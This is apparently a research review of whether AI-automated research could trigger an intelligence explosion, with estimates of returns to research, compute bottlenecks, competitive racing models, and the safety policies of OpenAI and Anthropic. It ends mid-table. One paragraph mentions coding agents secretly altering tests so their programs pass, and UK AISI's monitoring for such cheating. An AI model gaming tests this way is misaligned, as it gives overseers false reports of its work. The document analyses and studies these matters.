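If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, as METR estimates, the pace could now hold steady, slow as the easy ideas run out, or keep rising because each better model speeds up work on the next. If it keeps rising, a lead of a few months might become too large for anyone to close. But rivals can also catch up by copying, hiring or buying what they lack.

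### When progress speeds itself up

Most attempts to model this start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for research across a whole economy:

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*).

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, meaning everything that improves a model apart from more chips, and *R* is research effort. The exponent *λ* determines how much progress speeds up when effort rises. If *λ* is 0.7, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

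Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software, *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*), so it rises as software improves only if *λ* is larger than *β*.

Each doubling of software quality takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the one before. If *β* is 1, that is 0.87 times as long when *λ* is 1.2 and 1.23 times as long when *λ* is 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take about three years with the higher *λ* and 15 years with the lower. With the higher *λ*, the equation also gives infinite progress after 46 months. That can't happen, so at some point ideas must become harder to find than the equation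 allows.

Researchers usually report the ratio *λ*/*β*, which they call *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Even when progress is slowing, software can improve a lot at first. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in which *r* is 0.7, *λ* is 1, and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

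### Estimates of *r*

Nobody can yet observe *r* for fully automated research, so Eth and Davidson used the record of human research. For image recognition, they relied on an Epoch AI analysis that compared how quickly the computing needed for a given accuracy had fallen with how quickly the number of researchers in the field had risen. Epoch's central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The same method gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing programs need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

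Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate to a best guess of 1 to 4, because these figures mostly leave out improvements in post-training and entirely new abilities. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips, since researchers had more computing power every year in the period the data cover. Both adjustments are judgements, and they are large enough to determine whether the estimate implies that the speed-up will compound.

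Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates of *r* for three fields, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. Paper counts are a crude measure, partly because fields borrow from one another. The transformer, for instance, uses a kind of connection that came from computer vision research.

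*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works out what these numbers would mean. Its authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. *λ* averages 1.40 and *β* averages 1.01 across the three fields, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

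An average *λ* of 1.40 is odd, however, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally assume that the rate of progress less than doubles. If *λ* is 1 and *r* stays the same, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years, which is still very fast. The greater uncertainty is whether *r* is above 1, since the range of plausible values for two of the three fields includes numbers well below 1.

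Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects instead that the equation treats enough mediocre researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. Under the equation, some number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks AI has mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

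Capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough for progress to feed itself. If only efficiency improves, the AI systems doing the research have to wait for people to do the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli puts the return on capability at 3.45 and the return on efficiency at 1.07, and progress feeds itself only if both are above 1. This happened in 49% of his simulations. The share was zero among simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% among those with the fastest.

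His model counts the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips they would need for experiments and for training new models. If those chips run short, 49% is too high.

### Experiments need chips

A million AI researchers with no chips to test their ideas on might achieve very little. How much a shortage of compute would hold them back depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. Researchers can save compute by planning experiments more carefully, catching bugs before a run starts, or testing on small models. If such methods work well enough, *σ* is above 1, but if somebody eventually has to run the big experiment, *σ* is below 1, and adding labour without adding compute can raise progress only up to a limit.

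The table shows how much research effort would rise if labour grew and compute didn't, assuming that the two count equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30× | No ceiling |
| 1 | 10× | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 6× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates a maximum speed-up of about 30 times for the 0.83 case. The acceleration would eventually stop at that limit, but the limit is high enough that years of progress could fit into a few months first.

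Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *σ* from the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When chips get cheaper relative to staff, a company will buy more compute per employee, and the size of the shift shows how well one can replace the other. Their first estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. Their second was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

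The estimates differ because they make different assumptions about what research needs. The first assumes it needs raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when a cheap input can replace an expensive one. The second assumes research needs experiments close to the size of the largest models, which grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on these experiments even as the price rose, so they probably can't do without them.

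The data can't show which estimate is right. They cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption holds the number of near-full-size experiments constant, which is a serious problem for the second estimate. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. The two figures may define research differently, but they differ by a factor of 27.

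### Do small experiments find the big improvements?

If ideas that work on small models also work on large ones, AI researchers could get by with few chips. The evidence from past progress counts against this. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better methods made language-model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for those gains by removing improvements from a small model, one at a time and together, and retraining it. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding others from published research brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

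Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older network design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extended to 2023 computing budgets, their results account for a 3,360-fold gain. The move to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

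The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation. But if they are roughly right, some of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas was companies getting more out of existing ideas by building larger models. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would lose that benefit, as would a small developer competing with a large one.

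Past researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected models to keep growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an AI with limited chips would have reason to look instead for methods that get the most out of small training runs. Nobody knows how many such methods there are to find.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that, with a moderate compute limit (*σ* equal to 1), about two-thirds of research effort comes from compute and one-third from labour. If only labour grows, *r* falls to a third of its value, so their range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low for the speed-up to compound.

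### What growing compute changes

In practice, companies keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate from earlier in 2026 that the computing capacity of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. Epoch later estimated that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year.

With enough new chips, fully automated research could be much faster than today's even if it never became self-sustaining. Suppose *σ* is 1 and compute supplies two-thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate. Suppose also that companies use their new chips both for experiments and to run more AI researchers. If chips grow at a rate *g*, software eventually grows at a steady rate *s*, where

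*s* = *r*(*s*/3 + *g*).

If chips grow 2.5-fold a year and *r* is 1.39, as Chan and colleagues' averages imply, software would become about 11 times as efficient each year, compared with the usual estimate of three times for recent years. But Ho and Whitfill also calculated *r* from OpenAI's staff and compute instead of from papers, and their figures give about 0.96. Software would then become 3.6 times as efficient each year, hardly faster than with people doing the research. The available data therefore don't settle whether full automation would change the pace a great deal or very little.

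A growing supply of chips helps less if experiments have to grow with the largest models. From 2010 to 2024, the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. If that continued while the supply of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, a company could run 40–50% fewer near-full-size experiments each year. Training runs may have grown more slowly since 2024, judging by Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5.

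A large training run can also take three months or more, which limits a company to about four full generations a year, however many researchers it has. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion but not prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten their runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could make its next run a third as long and still train a model with ten times as much effective compute.

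### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in current models adds to research, which avoids guessing how a fully automated laboratory would work. They estimate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. In early 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, there was little sign that AI made engineers faster. Sixteen index points later, Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast, a gain of about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold.

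That is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. But 9% is an average, and later points may be worth more than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A company wouldn't take that many chips away from other research unless it thought the models were worth it.

An experiment by METR suggests a limit on what agents can do with more chips. METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task people compete on publicly. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars of computing per run they found hardly any more. People made slower progress but kept finding improvements. If agents mostly find the easy ideas, giving them ten times as many chips won't bring ten times as much progress. Newer models may keep finding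 improvements for longer.

Acceleration could also be limited to abilities whose results a program can check. The loop would then speed up only until further progress required an ability it wasn't improving.

On present evidence, a long period of fast progress seems more likely than an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. The estimates of *r* above 1 mostly ignore the need for experiments, and adjusting for that need lowers them to near or below 1. But these adjustments are based on years when people did the research, and none is precise enough to rule out an explosion.

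### The same lead can be worth more

If two developers follow the same path a fixed time apart, the leader's advantage in ability grows if progress accelerates and shrinks if progress slows. Suppose the gap is three months and the leader's software takes six months to double at first. The leader's software starts about one and a half times as good as the follower's. After ten doublings, with *β* equal to 1, it is more than three times as good if *λ* is 1.2, but only 5% better if *λ* is 0.7.

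This is one way to understand Amodei's statement, which Whitfill and Wu quote, that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that automated research would tempt states that want to overtake their rivals, since even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

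A leader may find it hard to keep this advantage to itself. Suppose OpenAI uses one model to build the next, and that one to build a third. If a rival can then use the third model, it can build the fourth without having paid for the first two, and might even finish it before OpenAI does. Rivals could also catch up by distilling the leader's model or stealing its weights. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute.

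A leading company can try to stop rivals copying its best model by keeping it in-house or selling a weaker version. This works only if nobody steals the weights. A company that withholds its best model for a year also gives up revenue that would have paid for more chips, while its rivals sell their best models. The faster AI's help with development compounds, the more worthwhile it is to give up that revenue. If chips remain the main limit, selling the model and buying more chips may be the better way to stay ahead, although it also gives rivals something to copy.

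### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies that both have AGI. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, how much hardware they have and, in some versions of the model, how much capital they have. Better AI leads to wider use, which produces experience that improves the AI and profits that pay for more hardware. Imitation and the time it takes to build things counteract this feedback.

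The leader gains a decisive economic advantage when the forces that widen its lead are stronger than those that narrow it. Suppose, as a simplification, that the leader's advantages on their own would widen the lead by 30% a year and imitation would narrow it by 20%. The lead then grows by about 10% a year and doubles in about seven years. If the percentages were reversed, it would halve in about seven years. A small lead can therefore become overwhelming or a large one disappear, depending on which force is stronger.

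Sytsma ran the model with thousands of combinations of assumed values, because nobody knows the true ones. The follower caught up in some runs, while in others a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion was enough to produce a decisive advantage but wasn't necessary, because experience and reinvested profits could produce one without it. The follower could often delay or avoid that slower kind of dominance, especially if it acted while the gap was small. Once an intelligence explosion was under way, the follower could usually do little.

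The results show what could happen without estimating how likely it is. The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that people can deploy it reliably and keep control of it. It also describes whole economies. Companies can lose an advantage faster than countries can, because it is easier for a researcher to change employers than to move a power station abroad. Companies can also fund AI with money from their other businesses, as Google and Meta do with advertising revenue.

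### How large the gaps are now

There is no sign in public models that any developer is pulling far ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level at the top, Google is close behind, and the best open-weight models trail by three to seven months, depending on the measure. At the recent pace of 1.6 points a month on Epoch's index, a four-month lag equals about 6 points.

Unreleased models could hide a larger lead. OpenAI has an unreleased model that is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on log-perplexity by about ten weeks of progress at the 2026 rate. Anthropic also has better models than the ones it sells. If both companies are ten weeks ahead of their own products, they are still level with each other, but open-weight developers are further behind than public scores suggest.

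The gap in months could also stay stable in the early stages of a compounding lead, because the leader's advantage in ability can grow while its advantage in time doesn't. A gap that kept widening in index points would be a better warning sign, especially between companies with similar numbers of chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect that even small differences in technical skill could open large gaps in capability if progress became self-sustaining.

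### Why small gaps keep the race going

When two developers are close together, the one behind has a good chance of overtaking the other by luck. Suppose the time each needs to finish its next model varies by about two months either way (one standard deviation), independently of the other. A follower that is one month behind then has a 36% chance of finishing first. The chance falls to 14% if it is three months behind and to about 1 in 90,000 if it is a year behind. With gaps like today's, a little more effort can change who finishes first, so both developers have reason to make that effort.

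A runaway lead would remove that reason. The follower could stop trying to win and sell cheaper models instead, and the leader could slow down without losing its place. A self-reinforcing race might end this way. But the prospect of such a lead intensifies the race beforehand, because each month at the front becomes worth more and second place may become worth much less. If followers also learn that their efforts have the most effect while the gap is small, as Sytsma found, they will try hardest just before the leader gets too far ahead to catch.

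A lead within one country might end only part of the race. If Anthropic left OpenAI and Google far behind, it would still have to consider Chinese developers, and the American government might not let it slow down. The follower with the most to lose could then be a state, which doesn't have to make a profit.

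## Does racing make developers less careful?

A developer in a close race can save time by hiring more engineers or buying more chips, neither of which makes its models more dangerous. It can also test its models less. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). "Competitive dynamics", meaning races that lead developers to release unsafe systems, tied with dangerous capabilities as the most severe. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. With practical safety measures, they thought the chance would be between 5% and 10%.

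That survey counted a million deaths as a catastrophe, but also $100 billion in financial losses, which is a much lower bar than extinction. The answers are also opinions, and many of the experts had probably read the same few theoretical models and news reports.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known of those models is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is a matter of luck, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A more cautious team is therefore less likely to win, but its AI is safer if it does.

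A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* is the enmity between the teams. If it is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have total enmity, so each gets nothing if the other wins, whether or not the winner's AI works. Their capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, and each team knows the other's. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the higher score wins. The weaker team would give up all its precautions for a chance of winning. If the leader's capability is 0.8 and its rival's is 0.5, the rival would score 0.5, so the leader would lose the race if its safety level were above 0.3. A safety level of 0.3 leaves a 70% chance of disaster. The leader's safety level equals its lead, which is one-third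 on average, so the average chance of disaster is two-thirds.

Less enmity lets the leader be more careful. If *e* is 0.5, the weaker team gets half the prize when the leader's AI succeeds. With the same lead of 0.3, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. The weaker team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3 to win, and a 30% chance of the whole prize is no better than the 60% chance of half that it gets by letting the leader win. The average chance of disaster falls from 67% to 42%.

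Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the chance of disaster in other cases too:

| Teams, range of capability and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, 0 to 1, total enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, 0 to 1, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, 0 to 1, total enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, 0 to 10, total enmity | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
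| Five teams, 0 to 10, total enmity | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

The danger is much lower when capability ranges from 0 to 10, because skill then usually decides the race and a weak team can't catch up by being reckless. Fear of disaster also lowers the danger. If two teams know their own and each other's capability, and both think a disaster is ten times as bad as losing, the chance of disaster is 9.7% even when capability ranges only from 0 to 1.

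Knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if all the teams are weak. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close, however good both are. But this can reverse when enmity is low, as in the half-enmity row, where teams that know every team's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

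More teams also usually mean more danger. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can see each other's public test scores, and those scores are close. In this model, that combination raises the risk. Hiding the scores might help, but outsiders need them to judge whether the AI systems are dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach an agreement.

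Teams in this model have some reason to be careful, because a team that cuts its safety makes its own victory more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, racers choose when to deploy their AI, and the risk of a catastrophe lowers every racer's payoff. That loss cancels out when a racer compares deploying now with waiting, so even a much worse catastrophe wouldn't make anyone wait longer. The paper also cites a finding by Growiec and Prettner that people become more impatient as existential risk rises, which makes them invest less in reducing it.

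Which result fits AI better depends on whether a company thinks its safety work could prevent a disaster. That belief gives it a reason to do the work, but it may see its own caution as pointless if it expects a rival to release something just as dangerous next month.

### Few firms or many

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

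Once enough firms are racing, they keep going even though each expects to lose from AGI on average. Suppose the winner gets 100, a disaster costs every firm 50, and five equal firms are racing with a 30% chance of disaster. Each firm gains 14 on average from its chance of winning (a fifth of 70% of 100) and loses 15 from the risk of disaster (30% of 50), so it expects to lose 1. If one firm quits and the risk falls only to 28%, that firm expects to lose 14. Each firm therefore does much better by racing than by quitting, although all five would be better off if nobody raced. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author of the paper, says firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

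Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer only if there are few enough firms, because they then have room to spend more on both safety and speed. If there are many firms, extra resources make the outcome more dangerous. Limits on chips could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with two or three developers, though they would still delay it.

A firm can also make its rivals safer by convincingly committing to slow down, because they then have less reason to hurry. The effect may be modest, as it is in Gan's model of three labs.

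Having more firms can be dangerous even if competition doesn't make any of them less careful, because each extra firm might wrongly decide that a dangerous model is safe. The firm that acts is the one with the most optimistic view of the risk, a problem sometimes called the unilateralist's curse.

### An experiment with 338 people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play companies in a technology race, and analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, two players simultaneously chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won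 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

A winner whose choices were all unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their points from the race, depending on their group. The chance was half as large if half their choices were unsafe, and the loser faced no such risk.

The researchers registered two main predictions before the experiment. They expected players to make safer choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players' general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how they raced. The data supported neither prediction. Players in both the 60% and 90% groups made unsafe choices about 56% of the time. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, made them 64% of the time.

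The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who also plays safe ties and gets 59 points. In the 90% group, a player who makes a single unsafe choice has only a 10% risk of losing everything and otherwise wins the whole prize. That choice is worth about 99 points on average, or 103 in the 60% group. But if both players always choose unsafe development in the 90% group, each can expect only about 7 points.

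Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. The strongest was that if a player's rival had chosen unsafe development in the previous round, the player's odds of doing the same were about 1.8 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 64%. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result could more easily have been chance.

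The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, being behind was linked to more unsafe choices, but the link was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival were, if anything, more likely to make another when they were ahead.

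The experiment can't show whether racing makes companies less careful, because every participant had a rival, which left no group for comparison. Participants also risked only a few pounds of their own, whereas a careless AI company could harm people who never chose to take part. Still, the results suggest that companies could make each other less careful by skipping tests when their rivals do, even if none of them particularly likes taking risks.

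### Less time for testing

The most direct evidence about real companies comes from a Financial Times report in April 2025. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given testers just days to assess its models. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had only days for o3, a more capable reasoning model. People involved said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

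Shorter tests aren't always worse. Testers had less experience when they examined GPT-4, and programs can now run many tests quickly. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's rules for dangerous models, updated the same month, combine automated tests with more detailed reviews. But the newspaper's sources also said that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, which automation alone doesn't explain. If the sources were right, competition made OpenAI less careful in this case. They were anonymous, however, and the comparison covers only two models.

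### If a rival goes first

OpenAI also wrote in its new rules, the Preparedness Framework, that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and included a response from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

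The argument for such a clause is sensible. If anyone can already use a rival's model to help make a weapon, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model will prevent fewer attacks and may mostly send customers to the less careful company. But the condition about overall risk is easier to meet when the world is already dangerous. Suppose one developer's careless release creates a 10% risk of a disaster, and four others each relax their safeguards enough to add half a percentage point. Each might reasonably call its own change small, but together they would raise the risk to about 12%.

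A company without competitors would not need this clause, so it is good evidence that competition affects what companies are willing to promise. It doesn't show that OpenAI has weakened a safeguard because of competition.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

In its original policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced this with a less strict policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

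Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The policy says this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

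Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. One was that nobody could tell clearly when a model had become dangerous enough to trigger the old rules. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. The company also blamed slow government action and a political climate hostile to regulation.

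The last reason was that one company might not be able to meet the strictest requirements on its own. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which said that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model's weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

Even the reasons that don't mention competition partly depend on it. A company without competitors would also face unclear tests and determined hackers, but it could wait for the laboratory trial to finish before building a stronger model, or delay a dangerous model until its security improved.

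Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
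| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers a close race with a careless rival, where the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic's first promise also holds only while Anthropic is ahead, much as the leader's safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model depends on its lead.

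Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, and it has since delayed a training run though no rule required it to. But a company's freedom to pause doesn't reassure its rivals the way a promise can. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right that a convincing commitment to caution makes other firms more careful, dropping one could make them less careful.

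The new policy requires more openness from Anthropic, which must now publish risk reports every three to six months and, in some circumstances, let outside experts review them. Even during the race, the old policy led Anthropic to introduce stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, at what the company called a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, which is some evidence of a race to the top. Competition therefore didn't stop these companies from adding protections they could afford, but it did make Anthropic unwilling to promise an expensive delay.

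### Ordinary accidents and catastrophes

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that markets and the courts already give companies good reasons to prevent small accidents and accidents that harm their own customers, because customers can leave and victims can sue. For example, a coding agent that secretly changes a test so that its program passes is a bad product, and a company that fixes this can expect to sell more. Competition does less to prevent cheating that customers never notice. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI model to look for cheating by other models in its tests, and treats its figures as lower limits because even specialists may miss some cheating.

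The incentives from customers and courts are much weaker for a catastrophe that mainly harms other people. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose an AI company has $100 billion and runs a 1% risk of an accident. If the accident would cost $10 billion, the company would pay $100 million on average, which is the full expected harm. If it would cost $10 trillion, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the company would pay only $1 billion on average, because the courts can't take more than its $100 billion. It therefore has reason to spend at most a hundredth of what prevention is worth to society. If the accident killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. A company may also expect the government to rescue it after a large accident, which would weaken its incentive further.

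When a company pays to develop a better way to control its models, its rivals may benefit too. This improves everyone's safety, but it makes each company less willing to fund safety research. Trout also thinks AI founders tend to be overconfident, so they may spend too little on safety even when carelessness would hurt their own company.

Trout's argument fits some of what AI companies have done, since promises that could make a company fall behind in the race have been hard to keep. But it doesn't explain why companies added protections against weapons, which bring in few customers. Some people who run AI companies care about preventing a catastrophe for its own sake, and others may fear that one would bring strict regulation.

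In 1979, a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The accident hurt the reputation of the whole American nuclear industry, including uninvolved companies. Trout thinks a similar AI accident would do the same to developers. Each developer therefore has a selfish reason to want its rivals to be careful, even if it would rather not spend more on safety itself.

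## Can competing developers slow down together?

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's call to slow down, but each runs a company that would fall behind if it slowed down alone. In Gan's model, a lab that nearly halts on its own achieves only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. To slow down much, rivals would have to do so at roughly the same time, and each would need some reason to believe that the others were slowing down too.

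### When two selfish firms would rather go slowly

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm that races for a year gains one unit of capability. Safety research makes AI harmless up to a capability threshold, which rises at a fixed rate *g* that is less than 1. While the leading firm's AI is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard rate *λ* of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

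Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit by *α*, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers it by a smaller amount, *β*. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by *α* − *β* a year. If both pace, meaning they advance at exactly the speed of the safety threshold, *g*, each firm's profit grows by only *g*(*α* − *β*) a year, but there is no danger.

An income that starts at 1, grows at a rate *a*, has a hazard rate *h* of ending and is discounted at a rate *r* is worth 1/(*r* + *h* − *a*) in total. If the hazard is constant and the firms start level at the threshold, the two options are therefore worth

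racing: 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*))

pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

Pacing is worth more when the expression under its fraction line is smaller, which simplifies to

*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up by pacing. If racing would make profits grow by 10% a year and *g* is 0.5, pacing lowers each firm's profit growth by 5 percentage points a year. Both firms are then better off pacing if the hazard rate is above 5% a year.

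Whether real developers are above that line depends on which forecasts they believe and how fast their profits could grow. A 10% chance of disaster over a decade is about 1% a year, so two selfish firms that believed that forecast would prefer to race. The AI Futures Project's 75% chance over 18 months is a hazard rate of about 92% a year, far above the line. But AI revenue has been growing much faster than 10% a year. If racing tripled profits every year, *α* − *β* would be about 1.1, and the hazard rate would have to exceed 55% a year for the firms to prefer pacing.

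These firms lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### When a slower pace would last

Two firms can both prefer joint pacing and still end up racing. A slower pace can last only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its strategy while the other keeps its own. The table lists the possible equilibria for *g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.30 and *β* = 0.20.

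| Hazard rate | General condition | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing |
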